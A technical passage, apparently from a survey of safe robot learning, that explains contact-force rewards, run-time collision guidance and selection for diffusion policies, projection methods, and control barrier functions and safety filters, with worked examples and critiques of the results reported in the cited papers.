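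Both lines simplify to $F_\tau - F_N$, so the reward falls at the same rate above and below 50 N, and the policy gains by being gentler at any force. In the final version this reward had a weight of 2, and reaching the object earned 500. Ignoring the smaller terms, a touch of 10 N earned 580 and one of 60 N earned 480. Even a touch of 250 N earned 100, more than not touching the object.

In 1,000 simulated runs, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. Adding the force reward with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without slowing the robot down. The final version doubled that weight and added terms for smooth movement and for taking large steps far from the hand and small ones near it. It exceeded 50 N in 0.2% of runs. Doubling the force weight without the other terms made the robot too cautious, so the improvement depended on both the force reward and how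 the arm approached.

Mulkana and colleagues also compared the final version with two methods that limit expected cost:

| Method | Success | Mean force | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 9.9 N | 0.20% |
| Soft actor–critic with a multiplier | 55.60% | 14.8 N | 0.20% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.33% | 6.1 N | 2.41% |

ContactRL and the multiplier method each had one violation, so ContactRL's advantage is in success and smoothness. One violation in 1,000 runs would be 0.1%, so the paper must have calculated the rates on some other basis. The method with the lowest mean force also failed most often, which is a reason to report force together with success.

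In 360 handovers between a real robot arm and 12 people, the force always stayed below 10 N, and it stayed below 7 N in 95% of trials. These results don't test the reward alone, because a filter also capped the tool's kinetic energy at 0.30 J. The paper claims that this cap keeps the force below 50 N, but under the spring formula, with DGUV's stiffness for a clamped hand, 0.30 J can produce 212 N. Staying below 50 N would require a cap of about 0.017 J. The forces were probably low because the arm approached more slowly and the hands were free to move. The participants had also been told to act cautiously, and some moved slightly to help the robot complete the pickup.

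### Sliding through a maze

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm had to slide a cylinder 2.5 cm wide through a printed maze about 1 m long, with corridors 5–6 cm wide. The policy had no camera or map, so the robot could find its way only through contact with the walls. The policy had trained only in straight simulated corridors.

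Huang and colleagues compared a policy that adjusts the shape of a smooth path with one that chooses a new velocity at every step. Both policies had the same safety rule, which limited mechanical power (roughly force times speed). Exceeding the limit incurred a penalty and could end the run. Both also had the same separate layer that scaled down commands that would use too much power or exhaust a fixed energy budget.

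| Measure on the real robot | Smooth path | Step-by-step velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| 95th percentile of force | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Average progress through the maze | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The smooth path gave lower forces and more successes, though the step-by-step policy got slightly further on average in the time allowed. The paper doesn't give the number of real trials. The 95th percentile leaves out the highest 5% of readings, where a damaging peak would be. Both policies spent some time above the power limit despite the scaling layer.

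A power limit doesn't control how hard a slow arm presses. At 1 W, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s can push with 10 N, but at 0.01 m/s it can push with 100 N, and when it stops, the power limit no longer restricts its force. This may not matter much in a plastic maze, but an arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table also needs a limit on force.

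## Applying a collision cost at run time

A collision loss in training covers only the kinds of obstacle the designer anticipated. If someone later leaves a wine glass beside a drawer the robot has to open, retraining the policy for that one glass is impractical. Generative policies, which turn random noise into a motion over several steps, let the designer apply the collision cost while the robot is running, without changing the trained network. The designer can use the cost to push the unfinished motion away from the glass at each sampling step (guidance) or to choose among several finished motions (selection). A program can also move a finished motion to the nearest one that satisfies the collision constraint (projection), then sample again from there.

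### Gradient guidance

Guidance adds one term to the sampling step of a diffusion policy:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \eta\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right) - s\,\nabla_{A^k} L_{\text{col}}(\hat A^0).$$

The first part is the ordinary step, which removes some of the noise that the network estimates. The last term shifts the motion in the direction that lowers the collision cost fastest. The guidance scale $s$ sets the size of that shift and plays much the same role as a penalty weight in training. With a hinge cost in metres, the gradient on a waypoint inside the margin has a length of about 1, so $s = 0.01$ moves the waypoint roughly 1 cm away from the obstacle at each step. *CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prints a plus sign before the gradient, but its cost rises near obstacles, so lowering it takes a minus sign.

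The method also works with large pretrained policies. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) describes OmniGuide as steering models with image and language inputs away from obstacles and towards task-relevant targets.

$\hat A^0$ is an estimate of the finished motion. Halfway through sampling, $A^k$ is still partly noise, and a waypoint that now lies inside a shelf may end up well clear of it. Subtracting all of the estimated noise at once gives a better guess:

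$$\hat A^0 = \frac{A^k - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to 1 for a nearly finished motion and close to 0 for pure noise.

Kaplan and Erkent measured how much this helps, using their sum of twelve box-based costs on the test problems from Motion Policy Networks. On the 1,800 problems that both of that project's planners could solve, the success rate rose from 91.44% with the cost evaluated on the noisy motion to 96.88% with it evaluated on the estimate. The gain was almost as large on two other sets of 1,800 problems. Success meant that the generated motion was free of collisions, so the test didn't include errors in following it.

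They also varied when guidance begins. Guiding only the last 32 of 256 steps solved 90.88% of the 1,800 problems, and guiding all 256 solved 96.22%. Under their own rule, guidance starts when the costs of 500 motions generated in parallel are most even. This solved 96.88%, only 12 more problems than guiding from the start.

### When the estimate runs through the obstacle

Suppose the safe routes pass 0.5 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of a post, and the sampling has not yet settled on either. The estimate of the finished motion is the average of the two routes, weighted by their probabilities. At even odds that is

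$$0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0,$$

which runs straight through the post. The estimate has a high collision cost even though both routes are safe. By symmetry, the gradient of a smooth cost at the centre of the post is zero, so guidance can't push the motion to either side. If the left route has a probability of 60%, the average lies 10 cm left of centre and guidance pushes the motion left, although neither route needed a correction.

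The estimate can also miss a real collision. If someone puts a box on the left-hand route, half of the possible finished motions hit the box, but the average of all the possible motions is half a metre away from it. The box adds nothing to the cost until the sampling starts to move towards the left-hand route.

Bhattacharya and colleagues trace the error to a swap in the order of two operations. For weak guidance, the ideal correction is the average of the cost gradients at all the motions that could still result, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(A^0)]$. That is too expensive to compute, so guidance uses the gradient at the average motion, $\nabla L(\mathbb{E}[A^0])$. For a single coordinate $a$ with average $\bar a$, the corresponding error in the cost is about

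$$\mathbb{E}[L(a)] - L(\bar a) \approx \tfrac12\, L''(\bar a)\,\text{Var}(a).$$

The error grows with the curvature of the cost and with the spread of possible motions. Making the cost steeper to better approximate a hard constraint therefore makes the estimate less reliable. Changing the guidance scale doesn't help, because the gradient is evaluated at the wrong point.

Averaging valid solutions can fail for robot arms even without an obstacle, because an arm can reach the same point with its elbow in different positions. Bhattacharya and colleagues found two sets of joint angles that put the hand within 0.02 mm of the same place, but the average of the two sets put the hand 31 cm from the target.

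They also tested guidance in a flat world with several routes to a goal, adding obstacles that were absent from the policy's training. In three scenes where one safe corridor dominated, the agent reached the goal without a collision in at least 98% of 200 runs. In two scenes where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used, it did so in 15% and 7% of runs.

### Weak and strong guidance

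The network also counteracts guidance by pulling each motion back towards what it learned. In a simplified example, a route must shift by 8 cm to clear an obstacle. At each step the network removes 20% of the shift so far, and guidance then adds 1 cm. The shift levels off at 5 cm, where the two effects balance, and the motion still collides. Doubling the guidance scale to add 2 cm per step allows a shift of up to 10 cm, enough to clear the obstacle. But a scale chosen for the hardest obstacle can distort the motion near all the others.

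Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem with three sampled motions at each of three scales. At a scale of 0.2, the motions stayed close to the obstacles and collided. At 0.5, the gradients around a central obstacle pulled neighbouring waypoints in opposite directions, so the path lost coherence and still collided. At 1.0, the paths avoided the obstacles but curved too sharply for the robot to follow.

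Overly strong guidance can look safe if the designer counts only collisions. When Yang and colleagues guided a policy that plans short blocks of actions, the robot had no collisions in a simulated scene with 25 small obstacles, but it reached the target in only 11% of runs and got stuck avoiding the obstacles in the rest. In harder scenes, its collision rate rose to between 12% and 21%, and it never reached the target.

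Their own method, CAPE, makes weak guidance go further by reusing earlier corrections. The robot executes the first 2 of 32 planned steps. The program then adds a little noise to the rest of the plan, to level 2 out of 25, and runs the guided sampling steps again from there. Each new plan starts from one that guidance has already pushed away from the obstacles, so small pushes add up. In a cluttered simulated scene that the robot saw only through a camera on its wrist, the results were:

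| Method, all with the same guidance scale | Success | Collisions | Plans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided plan | 36% | 64% | – |
| Repeated planning from pure noise | 50% | 50% | 4.4 |
| CAPE | 76% | 24% | 16.7 |

Adding more noise removed the advantage. At level 10, CAPE succeeded in 53% of runs, the same rate as runs that started from pure noise in that experiment.

The training data came from an empty scene, so guidance produced all the avoidance. But the cost treated the gripper as a sphere of radius 8 cm and ignored the rest of the arm, so the elbow could hit something without increasing the cost. A larger guidance scale wouldn't change that.

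Ren, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Preserving Guidance*, try to remove the harmful part of the push instead. They measure how strongly the predicted motion reacts to small changes in the observation, and treat a change in that sensitivity as a sign that guidance is pushing the motion away from the training data. If $u$ is the gradient of the guidance cost and $g$ is the direction in which the sensitivity rises fastest, they use

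$$\Delta = u - \frac{u^\top g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

For example, if $u = (3, 4)$ and $g$ points along the second axis, then $\Delta = (3, 0)$. This step keeps the sensitivity roughly constant. But if the only way out of a collision lies along $g$, the formula removes the whole correction.

In a simulated maze, the method lowered the average number of collisions from 0.071 with ordinary guidance to 0.016, and the paths were slightly shorter. Results in simulated street navigation were mixed. On the base policy that Ren and colleagues trained, the method raised the success rate from 48.9% to 64.4%, but average collisions per trial also rose, from 0.70 to 0.91. Collisions fell to 0.45 only when they also blended several sampled motions, giving more weight to stable and typical ones. On another policy, NoMaD, the method cut collisions from 0.78 to 0.64 without blending.

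The full system took 62 milliseconds per decision on a consumer graphics card, or 45 with fewer sampling steps, compared with 55 for NoMaD. Ren and colleagues describe the sensitivity measure as a practical proxy and say it doesn't certify physical safety.

### Sampling several motions and choosing one

Selection evaluates the cost only on finished motions, so it never evaluates the averaged route. It also needs no gradient, so even a yes-or-no collision check will work.

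Dalal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural MP*, used it with an arm policy that had learned from planned motions in a million simulated scenes. Four cameras recorded the obstacles as a cloud of points $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The program drew 100 motions from the policy and scored each by its overlap with the scene:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{d(q_t, p_j) < \epsilon\}.$$

This score counts the obstacle points that come within $\epsilon$ of the robot, summed over all steps, where $d(q_t, p_j)$ is the signed distance from the robot at joint angles $q_t$ to the point $p_j$. The robot executed the motion with the lowest score. On 64 real tasks, Dalal and colleagues reported success rates 23%, 17% and 79% higher than those of a sampling planner, an optimising planner and an earlier learned planner. Those comparisons involve the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of selecting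 motions by score.

If a share $p$ of the policy's motions are collision-free and the draws are independent, the chance that $N$ draws all collide is $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 25\%$, ten draws all collide 5.6% of the time and 20 draws 0.3% of the time. With $p = 1\%$, 100 draws all collide 37% of the time.

The motions drawn in a scene often do not succeed or fail independently. An average success rate of 25% could come from a policy that always succeeds in a quarter of scenes and always fails in the rest. The chance that every motion fails is then 75%, however many the program draws. All the motions in a scene can fail if a new obstacle blocks the only route the policy knows, or if they all rely on the same faulty camera image.

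The predicted scene can be wrong too. Dalal and colleagues assume that the obstacles stay still and the arm reaches every waypoint exactly. A motion with an overlap score of zero can still hit a person who steps forward after the program chooses it.

Errors in the collision checker matter more when fewer of the sampled motions are safe. Suppose the checker passes every safe motion but also passes 4% of the colliding ones. If 25% of the motions drawn are safe, those all pass, along with another $0.04 \times 75\% = 3\%$ that collide, so about 11% of the accepted motions are dangerous. If only 1% are safe, the figure is 80%. Drawing more motions makes it more likely that one passes but doesn't improve these proportions. Dalal and colleagues modelled the arm as a set of spheres and noted that this can be imprecise in tight spaces.

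Selection has since become fast enough for a walking robot. Yi and colleagues, who trained a humanoid on obstacles placed outside the space its recorded motions had swept, drew 32 candidate motions about 20 times per second. A second network scored each candidate by predicting future progress and collisions. It had learned from recorded runs, including some with obstacles added in the robot's path. The table gives simulated results, with success averaged over five tasks and contacts over the three tasks that involved a wall of 180 cubes:

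| Method | Success | Cubes touched |
|---|---|---|
| One motion | 72.4% | 13.2% |
| Best of 32 | 88.3% | 2.0% |

The last column is the share of cubes that the robot touched, not the share of runs with a collision. Drawing 32 motions took about 13 milliseconds, almost the same as drawing one, because the graphics card computes them in parallel. Beyond 32 motions, the benefit levelled off and the time increased.

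Yi and colleagues also compared selection with gradient guidance on six objectives, including walking speed, heading and arm height. They report that selection was less sensitive to its settings, while guidance needed careful tuning for each objective. Around moving obstacles, selection improved speed, heading and goal reaching by 41–44%, but arm height by only 34–35%. They suggest that objectives with more dimensions are harder to meet by sampling. Collision avoidance wasn't one of the six objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which method prevents more collisions.

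### Projection onto the permitted set

Projection replaces a motion $a$ with the nearest one in the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$P(a) = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert a' - a \rVert .$$

If a permitted motion exists and the solver finds the exact answer, every projected motion satisfies the constraint. The free space around obstacles isn't convex, so a solver can stop at a motion that isn't the nearest permitted one, or fail to find a permitted one.

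Projection can also leave collisions between waypoints. If the rule applies to each waypoint separately, projection can move two neighbouring waypoints to opposite sides of a post while the path between them still runs through the post. Requiring clearance along the whole path prevents this but makes the projection harder to compute.

Even a correct projection may interfere with the task. The nearest permitted motion can be jerky or swing the gripper away from the object it was about to grasp, because the distance $\lVert a' - a\rVert$ doesn't measure whether the motion is smooth or still serves the task.

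SafeDiffuser applies a correction at every sampling step instead of once at the end. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the correction as a small optimisation problem that keeps the step within a barrier condition, which limits how fast the sample may approach the edge of the safe set. Under the method's assumptions, this certifies the planned motion as safe, but not as one the policy would ever have produced. For example, if an obstacle blocks the left-hand route, the corrections bend the sample around it rather than drawing a new motion from the right-hand route.

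Diffusion predictive control with constraints also corrects the plan during sampling, and it comes closest to a guarantee about the robot's actual motion. It projects the planned states and actions using a model of the robot's dynamics, and tightens the constraints by a bound on the model's error (Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*). For example, if the rule requires 5 cm of clearance and the model's predictions can be off by 3 cm, the plan must keep 8 cm. If the bound is correct, the executed motion satisfies the original rule. If the robot picks up a heavy tool and the error grows to 6 cm, the guarantee no longer holds.

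### Sampling again near a safe motion

CS-Pi, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, uses the projected motion as a starting point for another draw:

1. Draw a motion from the policy.
2. Find the nearest permitted motion $a_c$ and its distance $\delta$ from the draw. If $\delta$ is close to zero, execute the draw.
3. Otherwise, mix $a_c$ with fresh random noise $\epsilon$ to get $n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon$, where $n = k/(k+\delta)$.
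4. Run the remaining sampling steps from there to get a new draw, and return to step 2.

If the loop reaches its limit without a permitted draw, the robot can execute the projection of the last draw. The constant $k$ sets the balance between the two simpler methods, redrawing and projection. With $k$ near zero, each round starts again from pure noise, so the loop redraws until a motion passes. The loop becomes equivalent to plain projection when $k$ is very large.

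The noise lets the policy turn a distorted motion back into a natural one, or switch to another route if the projection moved the draw far. How often it switches depends on $k$. In a shelf experiment with $k = 50$, the first projection moved the draw by 0.287 on average, which gives $n = 0.994$. With less than 1% noise, the new draw stays close to the projection, so the loop in that experiment probably repaired motions more often than it found new routes.

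Bhattacharya and colleagues don't prove that the loop converges. The guarantee for the planned motion comes entirely from the last projection and requires an exact solver.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues change the probabilities of the policy's motions. If $P(Y)$ is the probability of a planned motion $Y$, and $\Phi(Y)$ is a penalty that is zero for a permitted motion, they aim to sample from

$$Q_\beta(Y) \propto e^{-\beta \Phi(Y)}\,P(Y).$$

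This is called exponential tilting. Suppose 60% of the policy's motions collide, all with the same penalty, while 30% pass safely on the left and 10% on the right. At $\beta\Phi = 5$, the weight of the colliding motions falls from 0.6 to 0.004, which is a probability of 1% after normalization. The left and right routes rise to about 74% and 25%, still in a ratio of three to one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prove in general that, as $\beta$ grows, the probability of a violation falls towards zero and the relative probabilities of the permitted motions stay the same, provided that the policy gives them some probability to begin with.

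Slight violations are the hardest to remove. With a squared hinge and $\beta = 5{,}000$ per square metre, a single violation of 3.2 cm multiplies a motion's weight by 0.006, but a violation of 1 cm multiplies it by only 0.61. The controller therefore checks the finished motions and chooses only among those that pass. If too many fail, it raises $\beta$ before the next control step:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \kappa\,(f_t - \delta_{\max}),$$

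where $f_t$ is the share that failed, $\delta_{\max}$ is the share that the designer will accept, and $\kappa$ sets the speed of the adjustment. The controller also keeps $\beta$ between zero and an upper limit. This resembles the multiplier update in training, but it happens while the robot is running.

To draw from the tilted distribution, the method adjusts the sampler's random inputs. It computes the gradient of the penalty through all the sampling steps, so the penalty applies to a motion the policy would produce rather than an average of several. This means each adjustment takes more computation. With a limited number of adjustments, the draws only approximately follow the tilted distribution.

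When no motion passes the check, the controller tries a few more rounds. If those fail too, it applies the next action from its earlier plan. That action is safe only if the earlier plan passed its own check, the obstacles haven't changed and the robot has followed the plan accurately.

With PACT, Wu and colleagues aim at the same kind of tilted distribution by training a policy on sampling steps shifted by safety costs. They prefer training to applying a cost at run time because a run-time cost often depends on object positions, which the robot can obtain only with extra sensors or perception software.

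### Comparing the methods on one task

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same policy. A simulated arm with seven joints had to take a 4 cm cube from a shelf and place it on a table, with obstacles that weren't there in training. The redrawing method tried up to 100 motions. Trust Sampling, a form of guidance, makes several small corrections per sampling step and limits them according to how reliable the estimate is. Success means finishing a task without a collision, measured over 150 tasks.

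| Method | Success | Collisions | Network evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
| Trust Sampling | 53.3% | 12.0% | 1,104 |
| Redrawing until one passes | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 19.3% | 240 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

Gradient guidance had the fewest collisions but kept the arm away from the cube in most runs. CS-Pi collided slightly more often but completed the task two and a half times as often. Redrawing used 36 times as many network evaluations as a single draw and still collided in more than a third of runs, because safe motions were rare.

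CS-Pi had an advantage over the others because it could finish with a projection whenever its loop failed. The arm needed this projection in 14.7% of planning steps, but CS-Pi still succeeded in 74.0% of tasks without it.

The ranking changes in the flat world with several routes, where SafeDiffuser reached the goal safely in 100% of runs and CS-Pi in 99%. SafeDiffuser needed 92 network evaluations, compared with 283 for CS-Pi, and 83% of its runs stayed entirely within the area covered by demonstrations, compared with 86% for CS-Pi. These results make it hard to accept the paper's claim that only CS-Pi satisfies the constraint while keeping motions plausible. The team also chose the settings for all the methods, although it reported each one at its best.

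A count of network evaluations leaves out the time spent computing gradients and projections. The researchers measured the time per step on a real arm running π0.5, the pretrained model from the bottle experiment. The arm had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate without touching the obstacles.

| Method | Safe successes out of 20 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2 | 0.069 |
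| Gradient guidance | 5 | 0.139 |
| Trust Sampling | 4 | 0.135 |
| Projection | 8 | 0.099 |
| CS-Pi | 11 | 0.143 |

CS-Pi took about twice as long per step as the unconstrained policy. It beat projection by three runs out of 20, which could easily be chance.

### From the planned motion to the executed one

The same hardware experiment shows that a guarantee about the plan can fail before the arm moves. The loop ended with a projection in 91 of 1,879 planned blocks of motion, spread over 15 of the 20 trials. In theory, those blocks should have satisfied the constraint, but the planned motion still cut into the obstacle boxes by a median of 9.7 mm, and by more than 40 mm in the worst 5% of cases. The solver evidently hadn't found an exact projection. Among the blocks that passed without a projection, the median depth was zero and 95% were within 0.8 mm.

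The program estimated the boxes from camera data once per run. Allowing for a 3 cm error in a box and a 3 cm error in following the plan increases a 2 cm margin to 8 cm, which can leave no permitted motion in a crowded scene. The error bound in diffusion predictive control covers only the robot's dynamics, not errors in the map.

The humanoid's success rate averaged 88.3% in simulation but fell to 72% on hardware, where it succeeded in 18 of 25 trials. Yi and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to extreme poses that blocked the laser scanner's view and to errors in following agile motions. In the ten trials with moving obstacles, a motion-capture system helped the real robot by supplying the obstacles' positions.

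A plan covers only a short block of motion, so it can be correct and perfectly executed and still lead to a collision later. If the block takes a gripper into a narrow gap too fast to stop before the far end, it ends in a state with no safe continuation for any sampling method to find. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that neither CS-Pi nor any other method they tested can recover in such cases.

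## Barrier functions and safety filters

A hinge penalty has no effect until the robot is too close to an obstacle. A barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach, so it also restricts actions in states that are still safe. Designers can add that restriction to the training loss as another soft term, or have a program enforce it on every action while the robot runs.

### A robot approaching a wall

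A barrier function $h$ is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, every action has to satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The function only counts as a barrier if some permitted action meets this condition in every state.

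Suppose a policy sets a robot's speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, and the rule demands 5 cm of clearance. With $h = d - 0.05$, moving towards the wall reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. For $\alpha = 2$ per second:

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 m | 1 m | 2 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
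| 0.05 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always moves at the highest permitted speed, $h$ shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. If $h$ starts at 1 m, it falls to 14 cm after one second and 2 cm after two, but never reaches zero. If something pushes the robot to 3 cm from the wall, the limit becomes −0.04 m/s, so the robot has to back away. A hinge cost with the same 5 cm margin is zero at all four distances in the table.

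Real controllers act at intervals, so designers often use the version

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\beta)\,h, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this constant as a tuning parameter. At $\beta = 1$ the robot may take any step that ends in the safe set, while a value near 0 makes it slow down early. With an action every 0.1 seconds and $\beta = 0.2$, a robot with $h = 1$ m can move 20 cm in a step, or 2 m/s, as in the table. At $\beta = 1$ it could cover the whole metre in one step, at 10 m/s, which is safe only if it can stop instantly.

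A car can't stop instantly, and its controls set acceleration, not speed. If $h$ is just the clearance, acceleration doesn't appear in $\dot h$, so the condition can't determine when the car should brake. The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. Bouvier and colleagues explain that standard barrier functions need a relative degree of 1, but a position limit has a relative degree of 2 for a robot that commands acceleration.

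Including the stopping distance fixes this. Let

$$h = d - m - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $m$ is the margin and $a$ the strongest braking. If $u$ is the car's acceleration towards the obstacle, then $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and for a moving car the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

For a car at 10 m/s with $a = 5$ m/s², $m = 2$ m and $\alpha = 1$ per second:

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
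|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 18 m | 4 m/s² |
| 22 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 17 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so the car has a permitted action whenever $h$ is at least zero. The earlier stopping-distance cost, $\max(0, -h)$ with the same $h$, starts only at 12 m, when the car already needs full braking.

### Training a neural barrier function

For an arm with seven joints among several obstacles, nobody can write down such a simple formula, so designers may train a network $h_\theta$ to act as the barrier. The usual loss has three hinge terms:

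$$L = \underset{\text{safe } x}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\, \eta - h_\theta(x)) \;+\; \underset{\text{unsafe } x}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\, \eta + h_\theta(x)) \;+\; \underset{h_\theta(x)\ge 0}{\text{mean}}\,\max\big(0,\, \eta - \dot h_\theta(x,u) - \alpha h_\theta(x)\big).$$

The safe-state term pushes $h_\theta$ above a small margin $\eta$ in states the designer has labelled safe, and the unsafe-state term pushes it below $-\eta$ in collisions. The rate term penalises actions that would make $h_\theta$ fall too fast. A network that outputs 1 everywhere would have zero loss without the unsafe-state term, and one that outputs −1 everywhere would have zero loss without the safe-state term, because the rate term would then apply to no states.

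In the wall example, suppose the network outputs $h_\theta = 0.3$ at some state, with a slope of 1 per metre of distance from the wall. If the policy approaches at 1 m/s and $\alpha = 2$, then $\dot h_\theta + \alpha h_\theta = -1 + 0.6 = -0.4$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the rate loss is 0.41. Training can remove this loss by slowing the policy to 0.59 m/s or by changing $h_\theta$.

If the action $u$ in the rate term comes from the current policy, the barrier applies only to that policy. For a barrier that should work with any policy, $u$ is the permitted action that raises $h_\theta$ fastest.

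Irrecoverable states are difficult to label. If the designer labels a state safe when the car is 9 m from an obstacle and needs 10 m to stop, no network can satisfy all three terms in that state and the ones that follow. One remedy is to take the safe examples from runs that ended safely with the robot at rest, and leave doubtful states unlabelled.

Bouvier and colleagues point out that some methods that learn a certificate together with the policy can't guarantee that the certificate is valid, partly because the cost signal becomes sparse as the policy improves and violations approach zero.

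### What formal verification adds

The loss is computed only at sampled states, so even when it is zero, there can be violations between them. One way to rule these out is to require a margin at each sample that is large enough to cover its neighbourhood.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, proved how large that margin has to be. They worked with a safety index, which is a barrier function with its sign reversed, and a neural network that predicted the robot's motion. If every state lies within a distance $\delta$ of a sample, it is enough for each sample to have an action that meets the condition with a margin of

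$$\eta = k_\phi\,(1 + k_f T)\,\delta .$$

$T$ is the time step, and $k_\phi$ and $k_f$ limit how sharply the index and the predicted motion can change between nearby states. With $k_\phi = 1$, $k_f = 2$ per second, $T = 0.1$ seconds and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.012.

The difficulty is that the number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. On a regular grid with $\delta = 0.01$, covering a square with sides of length 1 takes about 5,000 points. A seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions of joint angles and speeds, and covering a 14-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes more than $10^{31}$ points. Wei and Liu need samples only near the boundary of the safe set, but that region is also 14-dimensional.

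The safety index has a fixed form, a distance term plus multiples of its rates of change, so only a few parameters have to be learned. An evolutionary search tried many parameter values and kept those that left the fewest sampled boundary states without a safe action. In simulation, a vehicle that used distance alone braked too late and crashed. The learned index prevented the crash and also worked with several obstacles.

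Formal verification checks a whole region rather than sampled states. A solver searches the region for a counterexample, such as a colliding state with $h_\theta \ge 0$ or a safe state where no action meets the rate condition. If a complete solver finishes without finding one, the conditions are proven to hold throughout the region. If it finds one, the designer can add that state to the training data and retrain.

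Many networks consist of units that output either their input or zero (ReLUs). For each unit, the solver has to consider both cases unless it can rule one out. If one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the first minus the second lies between −3 and −1, so a unit that receives this difference always outputs zero. The undecided units make the search hard, because 100 of them have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

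In practice, solvers do much better than the worst case. In 2021, Wei and Liu used the same encoding to choose safe actions with their motion model. Choosing an action for one known state took 0.36 seconds with a network of 100 units and 0.8 seconds with 200. Verifying a region is generally harder because the state can vary as well. Policies that take images as input can have millions of units. Even a successful proof applies only to the model of the robot.

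### Correcting each action

A safety filter makes it unnecessary to verify the policy network, because it checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the policy proposes $u_{\text{policy}}$, the filter solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

This resembles the projection of a generated motion, but it usually concerns one action at a time. For many robots, $\dot h$ is a linear function of the action, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard solvers handle quickly. If the only constraint has the form $g^\top u \ge b$, the answer is simply

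$$u^* = u_{\text{policy}} + \frac{\max(0,\; b - g^\top u_{\text{policy}})}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

Suppose $h = 0.3$ m and $\alpha = 2$, so the robot may approach the wall at up to 0.6 m/s. If the policy proposes 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s along it, the filter lowers the speed towards the wall to 0.6 m/s and leaves the motion along it unchanged.

If the conditions behind the guarantee hold, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there whatever the policy proposes, but it may not finish its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that would always reach its target can lose that property once a filter alters its actions. For example, if a post stands directly between the robot and its goal and the policy heads straight for the goal, the filter removes the forward motion and leaves no sideways motion, so the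 robot stops in front of the post permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, as well as endless cycles and paths that run off without limit. Stopping short is sometimes correct, as in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021), where an operator who doesn't know where the barrier is may command a target beyond it.

Filters can also make a learned policy's next proposals worse. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *LAGO Policy* that short-horizon corrections push the robot into states that are rare in the demonstrations, where imitation is least reliable. Their policy also predicts where the hand needs to go. If an obstacle blocks the direct route or the goal is far away, a separate planner computes the full path. That planner treats collision as one weighted term among others in its objective and models the hand as a sphere, so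 its path lacks a barrier function's guarantee.

### What the guarantee assumes

The filter's guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The barrier is valid, unlike clearance alone for a car.
- The model of the robot's motion is correct. If a wet road halves the car's braking and it starts to brake at 12 m, as the table requires, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.
- The sensors report every obstacle in the right place.
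- Some permitted action meets all the conditions at once. Suppose a wall ahead limits a robot to 0.2 m/s, while a person approaching from behind requires it to move forward at 0.5 m/s or more. Each condition is possible by itself, but no speed satisfies both.
- The controller acts often enough. With $\alpha = 20$ per second and $h = 5$ cm, the continuous-time condition permits 1 m/s. If the robot holds that speed for 0.1 seconds, it travels 10 cm and overshoots the limit by 5 cm.

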